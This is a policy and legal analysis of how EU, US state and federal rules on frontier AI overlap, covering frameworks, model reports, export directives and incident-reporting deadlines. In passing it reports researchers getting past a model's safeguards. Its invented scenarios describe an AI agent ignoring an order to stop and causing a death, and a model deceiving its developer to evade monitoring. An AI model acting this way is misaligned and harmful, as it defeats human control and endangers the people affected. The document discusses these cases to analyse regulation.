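The EU Code is the most developed attempt to make a firm-wide document and a model-specific one work together. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires a developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and to complete the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. In the Model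 Report, the developer applies those criteria to the model and lists the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

Some of the Code's rules reduce duplication. A developer can refer to information it has already sent to the AI Office instead of sending it again, and it need not repeat parts of an earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate. It may cover several models in one report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer that includes rules for writing and updating model reports, so a company can plan for firm-wide and model-specific obligations in one document.

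If an incident with one model suggests that the framework is inadequate, the developer must reassess the framework without waiting for the yearly review. The link from the framework back to individual models is weaker, because the Code's examples of reasons to update a Model Report do not include a change of framework. The developer would have to notice that the change undermined its earlier justification, or wait for the six-monthly update it must make for its most capable models. Each framework update carries a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed, so an official can at least work out which version applied when the developer wrote a report.

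The Code also lightens the work for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which a developer compares with one whose risks it has already judged acceptable. For a given risk, the new model must meet all of these tests:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
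- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates. This could save a lot of work on small variants but little on a new flagship, which will normally score higher. The developer makes the comparison itself, and the reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, even one that never went through the full assessment. A regulator that copied the idea for formal approvals would want to choose the reference models itself.

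The FRONTIER Act has separate tests for changes to frameworks and changes to models. A "material" modification is a significant change to the framework, including to how the developer assesses or reduces catastrophic risk, and the developer must justify it publicly within 30 days. A "substantial" modification is a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The developer must then publish a new transparency report, as under the state laws. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for both.

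If Larch raised a risk threshold in its framework, that would be a material change, but it would not automatically require new reports on models already released. If Larch published a model's weights, that would be a substantial modification even if the framework stayed the same. A quick patch like the one for Larch 4 would probably be neither. The definition of a substantial modification seems too narrow because it covers only changes in how a model is deployed. A developer could retrain a model heavily, offer it in the same way, and argue that it had made no substantial modification. Licensed verifiers at the very largest developers would have to respond to "material changes to a frontier model", but the bill does not define that phrase.

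### When one permission fails

A firm can lose its licence and its model approval at different times. Suppose Larch loses its firm licence while its model, Larch 4, still meets all its conditions. If Larch had falsified test results or lost control of its weights, the regulator should withdraw the approval too, because the approval relied on those results and that security. If Larch had only missed a fee, withdrawing a sound approval would punish the model's users for an administrative fault.

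The FRONTIER Act does not draw this distinction. Like New York's law, it would bar a large developer from operating any frontier model without a current filing and fee. Its penalty is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, so a missed filing would probably lead to a fine rather than a shutdown, although the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban.

A better rule would void a model's approval only when suspending the company's licence changes a fact that the approval depended on. Regulators could apply this rule if each approval listed those facts, as the EU Model Report lists the conditions under which its justification would fail. Each list should include the fact that the company has people who can monitor and repair the model, since even a well-tested model becomes less safe if nobody can fix it. A suspension might therefore stop new training and releases but let the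 company maintain its approved models under supervision.

A company should not lose its licence just because one model turns out to be unsafe. The failure may be specific to that model. But it may also show that the company's testing is poor, which is a reason to review the licence and the approvals that relied on the same tests. Similarly, under the EU Code, an incident can prompt a fresh assessment of the company's safety framework.

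If a model's lighter treatment depended on a reference model that has since lost its status, the Code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. The developer's other duties continue during those six months, which would be far too long to wait if both models shared a dangerous flaw. The developer must still restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are no longer acceptable, and an incident with a similar model is among the Code's reasons for updating a Model Report.

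### How far careful drafting helps

Lawmakers could prevent many clashes by stating which rule prevails, which version of a framework an approval refers to, and when a developer may make an urgent fix without permission.

SB 53 has some precedence clauses. Its duties add to those under other laws, but the Act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The word "strictly" suggests that extra cost alone would not count as a conflict. The clause covers contracts but not orders, so a federal testing agreement might displace part of the Act if it counts as a contract, while a condition in a federal approval could do so only through preemption. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not specify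 whether such an order overrides the developer's duty to follow its own framework.

A precedence clause would not have solved Larch's problem in September. Giving the approval precedence would have left the flaw unfixed until the review ended, while giving the framework precedence would have let Larch escape any condition it disliked by writing something different into its framework. Larch could also add a sentence saying that nothing in the framework requires it to breach an approval, but it could then use the regulator's delays to excuse almost any broken promise.

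An exception for urgent fixes would work better. Larch could release the patch on 12 September and notify the regulator the same day, much as brand-name drug makers can strengthen a warning before the FDA has reviewed it. However, a company might describe an upgrade as a fix, or retraining a model to refuse one kind of request might change its behaviour elsewhere. Lawmakers could limit the exception to changes that block requests or restrict access, and require a short automated test first. The EU Code already uses lighter tests of this kind between full assessments. Changes to the weights could still need a review, but a faster one, and the regulator could order the company to reverse a fix that made things worse.

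Version dating would solve most problems caused by revised frameworks, provided that the approval also specified which amendments take effect automatically. Redaction clauses like California's would solve most problems caused by secret conditions. With all these clauses in place, Larch could always have complied. It would still have waited four weeks for the second test, because the regulator did not trust Larch's test, and spent $20 million on its servers, because the four models shared the same machines.

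## Several agencies of one government claiming the same conduct

Larch, the invented company, had only one regulator to satisfy, but real American developers dealt with at least five federal bodies in 2026, none of which was applying a statute written for frontier AI. In June, officials helped test an Anthropic model before its release, and the same government restricted the model three days after it came out.

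### The June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a process in which developers would release such models only after proving them safe, according to CSIS. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, was milder. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final text allows 30.

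The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divides the work among several agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The three agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, through the standards institute that houses CAISI.

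Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as a source of licensing power, but they can still use powers they already hold, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing authority. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

### The export directive

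Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has heavy safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, the company received a government directive to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

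The directive was an "is-informed letter", by which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly often to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows Commerce to require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

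Both grounds were legally doubtful. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using rules about a few countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

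A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It adds that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is the restricted company's own account, and Commerce may have had other intelligence. If the account is accurate, CAISI, one part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of safeguards whose failure had led another part to pull the model.

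The restriction ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A second letter, dated 30 June, lifted the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 18 days of controls. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

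### From GPT-5.6 to the task force

On the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview of its next model, GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch but limited access at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes both the company and the Axios report.

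This went further than the June order, which describes government access before a model reaches trusted partners but contains no step at which officials clear a model for wider release. OpenAI's 12-day wait came just before that wider release. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell whether it had added a clearance step.

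On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord relies on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither list includes anyone from Commerce, which had imposed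 and lifted the only binding restriction. Trump did not say what powers the task force would have (The News International, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*).

| Body | Layer | Role in 2026 | Legal basis | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Model | Sets the classified threshold for covered models | Executive Order 14409 | None under the order |
| Treasury and CISA | Model | Design the voluntary framework with the NSA | Executive Order 14409 | None under the order |
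| CAISI | Model | Tests models and safeguards | Agreements with developers | Only what a developer has agreed to |
| Commerce, through its export bureau | Model | Required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Binding, but legally contested |
| Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) | Firm | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February | Procurement law | Can exclude a supplier from defence work |
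| Super Intelligence Force | Not specified | Coordinates the federal effort on AI | Presidential announcement | None announced |

Two federal departments acted against Anthropic in the same half-year under unrelated laws, one against the company and the other against its models. Clearing Fable 5 did not remove the supply-chain designation, which the company and the administration were still litigating that summer.

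The Defense Department's needs could also have clashed with Commerce's directive. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that a presidential memorandum, signed in the same week as the June order, bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems the military depends on unless the government approves first. Anthropic could obey Commerce at once only by switching Mythos 5 off for everybody, but if a military unit had depended on the model, Anthropic would have needed permission to switch it off for that unit. The two duties would have conflicted until an official gave permission. The repair could have raised the same problem, since a filter that blocks more requests modifies the system and arguably degrades it.

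### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, although no single step did so. After the government forced one company's models off the market, the others had good reason to treat a request as an order. The think tank worries most about secrecy and favouritism, because a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It accepts that the executive may need temporary power to restrict models, but wants Congress to attach disclosure requirements and court review.

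The administration answers with section 3(c) and by repeatedly describing the arrangements as voluntary. In September, Trump said the companies were "going to be policing each other" (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Lutnick, by contrast, wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

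For 18 days, the law as Commerce read it required an actual licence for Anthropic's two models, so "de facto" is too weak a term for their case. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, because OpenAI complied with a request and nobody knows what the government would have done if the company had refused. But a developer planning its next release would be unwise to risk refusing, so the practice probably works much like model approval, without a published test, a deadline or an appeal.

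It is also unclear whose approval is enough. Lutnick wrote that the work on Fable 5 was meant to "ensure alignment across the US Government", which suggests that several agencies had to be satisfied. Anthropic had dealt with the Treasury, Commerce, two White House offices and the national security agencies over the preceding ten weeks. The company wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

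### Why legislatures create overlap

Congress did not plan this overlap. It passed the export law four years before ChatGPT appeared, and the defence procurement rules were not written with chatbots in mind. In *Duplicative Delegations* (2011), Jason Marisam describes how broad grants of power can unintentionally cover the same function. He also argues that overlapping statutory powers need not lead to duplicated work, since agencies with limited budgets have reasons to leave a task to another agency. That restraint is weaker for frontier AI because every national security agency wants a say in it.

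Some overlap is deliberate. Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) treats it as a way for legislators to control agencies they cannot easily watch. Two agencies with the same power compete, and each produces information that exposes the other's mistakes. But overlap can backfire if each agency waits for the other to take on an unpopular task. In this case, the second agency acted quickly on a bypass that had not stopped the launch.

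Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), also attribute overlap to congressional politics. Committees protect the agencies they oversee, so a compromise often gives each committee's agency a share of the work. Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies is usually the answer, because it is politically hard and loses expertise, and they focus on coordination. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would add to the overlap by creating a new regulator in Commerce, unless they also limited the export and procurement powers.

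### The count of cyber incident rules

The best count of overlapping federal duties comes from cybersecurity. A 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security to review the rules for reporting cyber incidents to the federal government. Its September 2023 report, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, found 45 requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. The requirements differed in what counted as an incident, when the reporting deadline began to run and what companies had to include.

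No company falls under all 45, but a frontier developer could easily fall under several. If hackers stole its model weights, a defence contract might require it to tell the Defense Department within 72 hours. If its shares traded publicly, it would also have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material. The developer could easily meet both deadlines, but telling investors would make the theft public, and investigators may want to keep it quiet. The Securities and Exchange Commission allows a delay if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, so the developer would need the Justice Department's help to postpone a disclosure that the commission requires.

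Homeland Security recommended a common definition, a standard form, model deadlines and possibly a single website for reports. Progress has been slow. The same 2022 law requires CISA to write a general rule for critical infrastructure, giving companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. A company that already gives another agency substantially similar information in a similar time must still report to CISA unless the two agencies have signed an agreement to share the reports.

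The 2023 count shows how duplication builds up when each agency writes a reasonable rule for its own purposes. It does not measure the cost of complying, and 45 short forms might cost less to complete than one badly designed form. The main lesson for AI is that agencies could agree on a definition of an AI incident far more easily before several of them have written their own.

### Two penalties for the same conduct

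Fining a firm twice for one mistake can be unjust, which is a more serious problem than the nuisance of reporting twice. The European Union limits duplicate fines more strictly than the United States. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence, and the EU Court of Justice also applies the ban to heavy administrative fines.

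Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million in 2011 over a discount scheme. The competition authority fined it another €37.4 million over the scheme in 2012, after taking the first fine into account. A Brussels court annulled the smaller fine in 2016, and bpost argued that this final decision protected it from the larger one. In *bpost* (2022), the EU Court held that the ban depends on whether the facts are the same, whatever each law calls the offence. But it allowed two authorities with different, complementary aims to act on the same facts if:

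- clear rules let the company foresee that both might act and would coordinate
- the two authorities coordinate closely and act within a short time of each other
- the penalties together are in proportion to the seriousness of the offences.

The Court decided *Nordzucker* on the same day. Germany had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million for taking part in a cartel, and Austria's competition authority then brought its own case, relying on a telephone call that the German decision had also mentioned. Both authorities were enforcing the EU's ban on cartels, so they could not claim different aims. A second penalty was unlawful if the German decision had covered the cartel's effects in Austria, but if it had covered only Germany, the facts were not the same and Austria could go ahead.

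These rulings would probably let the European Commission fine an AI developer for poor model security and a privacy authority fine it for the resulting leak of personal data, as long as the two worked together. Two authorities enforcing the same security duty could not both fine the developer for the same leak.

American law protects companies less. The Constitution bars double jeopardy, but in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that a state and the federal government may each prosecute the same act because they are separate sovereigns. Alabama and the federal government had each convicted Terance Gamble of possessing the same gun. Two federal agencies belong to one sovereign and cannot use that rule, but they rarely need it because the Court held in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) that the Double Jeopardy Clause bars only a second criminal punishment.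 In that case, three Oklahoma bankers had paid a federal banking regulator between $12,500 and $16,500 each and accepted a ban from the industry, and prosecutors could still charge them over the same loans.

Almost every penalty in the frontier AI laws and bills is civil. A developer that misdescribed its safeguards could therefore owe one fine under a future AI statute and further payments to the FTC or the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading consumers or investors. Since 2018, the Justice Department has told its lawyers to coordinate with other authorities and avoid "piling on", but a company cannot enforce that policy in court. A clause requiring each agency to deduct what the developer has already paid for the same conduct would bring American law closer to the rule in *bpost*.

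### What coordination can fix

Freeman and Rossi group the tools for coordinating agencies into consultation duties, agreements between agencies, joint rules and management by the White House. The Super Intelligence Force belongs in the last group. A president can settle a dispute between departments in an afternoon, faster than any other tool allows. But a task force has no legal powers beyond those its members already have, and the next president can abolish it.

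Agencies can write a memorandum of understanding with little effort and without Congress. In 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC reportedly agreed that the Justice Department would lead any antitrust investigation of Nvidia and the FTC would lead any investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. Such agreements are fragile, however. In 2002, the same two agencies agreed to divide whole industries between them, but the agreement collapsed within three months, after Senator Ernest Hollings, who had influence over their budgets, objected. Companies usually cannot enforce a memorandum and may not even know it exists.

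Joint rules last longer. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal car safety regulator issued matching standards for greenhouse gases and fuel economy, so that a carmaker could meet both with one fleet. In 2021, three banking regulators agreed on a single 36-hour deadline for reporting serious computer incidents. But joint rules can be slow to write. Five financial agencies took more than three years to finish the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. If a joint rule naming particular AI tests took that long, it would be out of date by the time it was issued. Agencies could more sensibly use a joint rule to set who does the testing, what the developer submits and the deadlines, and leave the choice of tests to technical guidance.

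How much a consultation duty constrains an agency depends on what happens when the other agency disagrees or stays silent. The June order required the designers of the framework to consult Commerce, but did not require Commerce to consult them before using its export powers. The EU Court set a stricter duty in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). A competition authority that wants to judge whether a company broke privacy law must first consult the privacy regulator and may not contradict its decisions. If the privacy regulator does not answer within a reasonable time, the competition authority can proceed.

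A similar duty with a much shorter deadline would suit released models. It could require Commerce, before restricting a model, to send the reported flaw to CAISI and the NSA and wait 48 hours for their findings, unless an attack was already under way. If Anthropic's account is right, two days would have been enough to discover that a much smaller model could write the same exploit. But the duty would help only if officials lacked information. CAISI and the export bureau both answer to Lutnick, who could have asked CAISI to check the bureau's concern without a formal agreement.

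## State, federal and EU rules applied to the same model

From January 2027, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union will all be applying their own rules to the same frontier models. Nobody has the authority to settle disagreements among them, as Lutnick could between two parts of his own department. To see how much work this creates, suppose that the invented company Larch releases a new model, Larch 5, on 1 March 2028, after the last of the Illinois duties has begun, and that today's rules still apply. Larch used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model, had revenue of $4 billion in 2027 and has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice.

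### Which models each law covers

Larch 5 is above every threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be below the states' threshold of 10^26 but above the EU's 10^25, so normally only the EU's rules for systemic risk would apply to it. Revenue affects a developer's duties only under the state laws. A start-up with revenue of $100 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have the EU's full duties for systemic risk. In the states it would have to publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but it would not need a framework or an audit. The main penalty clauses in all three state laws name only large frontier developers, so the start-up could apparently miss an incident deadline without risking those fines.

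The EU also covers more kinds of harm. The state laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, adds large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and its category for cyber risk includes help given to human hackers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. An assessment that Larch writes for the EU will therefore cover most of what the states require, but one written only for the states would omit some risks that the EU covers.

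Even the three state laws, which are nearly identical, differ in places. Suppose Larch gives a university access to the model for research before the launch. The Illinois Act does not count this as deployment, because it excludes access given mainly for research, development or evaluation. California and New York exclude only development and evaluation, so the same access might require a transparency report there.

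### The release

The EU duties start first. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Larch then sends the AI Office its confidential Model Report by launch, and may also give American officials up to 30 days of early access under the voluntary federal framework.

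Larch can publish one transparency report on its website for all three states, as long as the risk summaries are machine-readable, which only Illinois requires. It can also use one framework for all three. The statutes list the same ten topics, but California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy the other two.

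Larch has to keep its public and confidential documents consistent. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Larch told the AI Office in its Model Report that a safety test had gone badly but published a reassuring summary at home, an attorney general who obtained the report could use it as evidence that the summary was misleading.

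Paperwork about the company itself is harder to combine. Larch renews its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and sooner if the details change. California lets the developer set a reasonable schedule for the summaries of risks from internal use, but New York's office must agree to any departure from the three-month default.

New York's amended law contains no audit duty, but some secondary sources say it does. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that the state requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough to fall under the law, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also lists audits among the New York duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly reports that there is no audit duty and explains that earlier drafts had one. Larch therefore needs one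 company audit a year, for Illinois. This audit will not replace the outside evaluation that the EU Code normally requires, because the auditor does not test the model.

If Larch's staff skip a test promised in its framework, California, New York and Illinois can still each fine it for breaking that framework. The maximum fines for a first violation total $3 million, and none of the three laws requires a state to deduct what Larch has paid to another. The attorneys general of California and New York could learn of the lapse from the audit report, since Illinois requires Larch to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

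### Who hears about an incident, and when

The state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", and the EU rules require reports of a "serious incident". The table lists the duties of a large developer that has signed the Code.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
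| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having enough facts for a reasonable belief | Having enough facts for a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's known or likely involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California | No separate deadline |
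| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model's role, the response, advice to officials; later, the root cause |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law, but the state may pass reports to other government bodies | Same as California | Same as California | Officials must protect business secrets and other confidential information |
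| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The 72 hours for Illinois come from the enacted text, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figure. California's 15 days are in the copy of the statute that AGORA reproduces. Under the EU Code, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

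- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

For general-purpose models, the AI Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay". These periods come from the Code, although the law firm BCLP attributes them to the Act. A developer that has not signed the Code must still meet the Act's vaguer standard. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines does not automatically breach the Act, but it would find it hard to argue that a late report was prompt.

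The EU's maximum fine is far higher than the states'. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it will set the limit for almost every company that meets the states' revenue test. Larch could owe up to $120 million, which is 40 times the combined maximum for a first violation in the three states.

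### An invented incident

A Belgian company uses an agent running on Larch 5 to help operate part of the electricity grid. At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 June 2028, Larch learns that the agent ignored an order to stop and switched equipment on and off until several transformers burned out. A patient at home died when their ventilator lost power. The same agent is still running at other sites.

All three state laws cover a loss of control that causes a death, and none requires the death to occur in the state. New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, as Larch 5 is. A death in Belgium caused by a loss of control of Larch 5 must therefore be reported in California, New York and Illinois as well as in Brussels.

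| Deadline | What Larch owes |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 June, 9 a.m. | A warning to a suitable authority, because the danger continues |
| Wednesday 7 June | First report to the AI Office, because of the damage to the grid |
| Thursday 8 June, 9 a.m. | Reports to New York's office and to the Illinois agency and attorney general |
| Thursday 15 June | EU report of the death, which the first report can already cover |
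| Tuesday 20 June | Report to California |
| Early July | First EU update, if the incident is still unresolved; further updates at least every four weeks |
| Within 60 days of the incident's resolution | Final EU report |

After Tuesday's warning, Larch could meet every first deadline by sending one report to all five offices on Wednesday. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Larch could fill in the template and add a line for the states on why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use. It would know less on Wednesday than two weeks later, but the three state laws allow amended reports.

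The different starting points of the reporting periods cause more trouble. The Code's period can begin when a developer considers it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm. New York's and Illinois's periods begin once there are facts that support a reasonable belief, and California's begins on discovery. If Larch's engineers had suspected the agent on Thursday 1 June but confirmed its role only on Monday, the EU report might have been due on Saturday 3 June. To be safe, Larch would have to count every period from an early suspicion.

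It is also unclear whether Tuesday's warning replaces the ordinary report in California and New York. Both statutes make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which might mean that only the 24-hour duty applies. But the warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, which might be the Belgian police, so Larch would be unwise to assume that it need not also report to the state offices.

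### Incidents that only one side covers

Reporting early does not help when the laws define an incident differently. The next table leaves out the timing differences between California and New York and shows only whether a report is due.

| What happens | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal the weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within five days |
| A criminal uses the model to direct a cyberattack that permanently damages a power station, and nobody is hurt | Probably not, because a human directed it | Yes, within two days |
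| The model's advice leaves one user seriously ill | Probably not | Yes, within 15 days |
| The model deceives Larch to get around its monitoring during ordinary work, which materially raises catastrophic risk but does no harm | Yes | Probably not, unless it led to a security breach |

Each list includes incidents that the other omits. All three states require a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. This is the most surprising case, because securing weights is one of the main purposes of the state frameworks. California's Act has a second definition of a critical safety incident, in its whistleblower chapter, that also covers a theft causing only property damage, but that definition does not govern reports to the state.

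Larch could report anything on either list to every authority. This would add some paperwork and, more importantly, might make its reports less confidential. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. That exemption arguably doesn't cover a report about stolen weights if the theft hurt nobody, so Larch might have to rely on another exemption to keep the report from journalists and competitors. Shared definitions would therefore help a developer more than shared deadlines would.

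The EU definition is also hard to apply. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, wrote that the Code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents open and that its rules on compliance and audit structures might conflict with companies' existing processes. The open criteria give developers some leeway, but two companies could disagree about whether the same event must be reported.

### One template in three states

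The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share the compute threshold, the revenue test, the definition of catastrophic risk, the four kinds of critical safety incident and the ten framework topics, largely word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the New York amendment may ease some of the problems of complying in several states. Opponents of state regulation complain of a fragmented patchwork, a concern that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* discusses. That complaint fits the three frontier laws poorly, though it does fit AI law as a whole, since states have passed separate rules on chatbots, hiring and much else.

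None of the three statutes forbids what another requires. Larch can satisfy all of them with one framework, one transparency report and one audit, plus separate filings and a report to each state when something goes wrong. California and Illinois have stopped their cities and counties from adding rules, although California's ban covers only rules adopted since the start of 2025.

The Illinois bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to none and its Senate by 52 to five, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which suggests that more states could copy the template. But New York added the disclosure statement and a faster incident deadline to the template, and Illinois added the audit. WSGR Data Advisor considers the Illinois law broader and more burdensome than the Trump administration appears to want from the states. Bills in Congress would displace some or all of these laws.

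The three texts could also diverge without any new state joining. New York's office may require further reports or publications, including information after an incident. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If California raised its compute threshold to 10^27 and the others kept 10^26, a model in between would need reports in two states instead of three. A compliance team could easily manage that change, since it would mean less work. A change to the definition of catastrophic risk would be harder to manage, because it would alter the assessment on which every document is based.

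### A federal secret in a state report

Federal secrecy rules could conflict with state law more sharply than the states' laws conflict with each other. Suppose federal testers find that an unreleased Larch model is exceptionally good at hacking, and classify the result. The developer must still send all three states its next summary of internal-use risks. The states' redaction clauses apply when a developer "publishes" a document, so they may not cover these summaries, which go to state officials in confidence.

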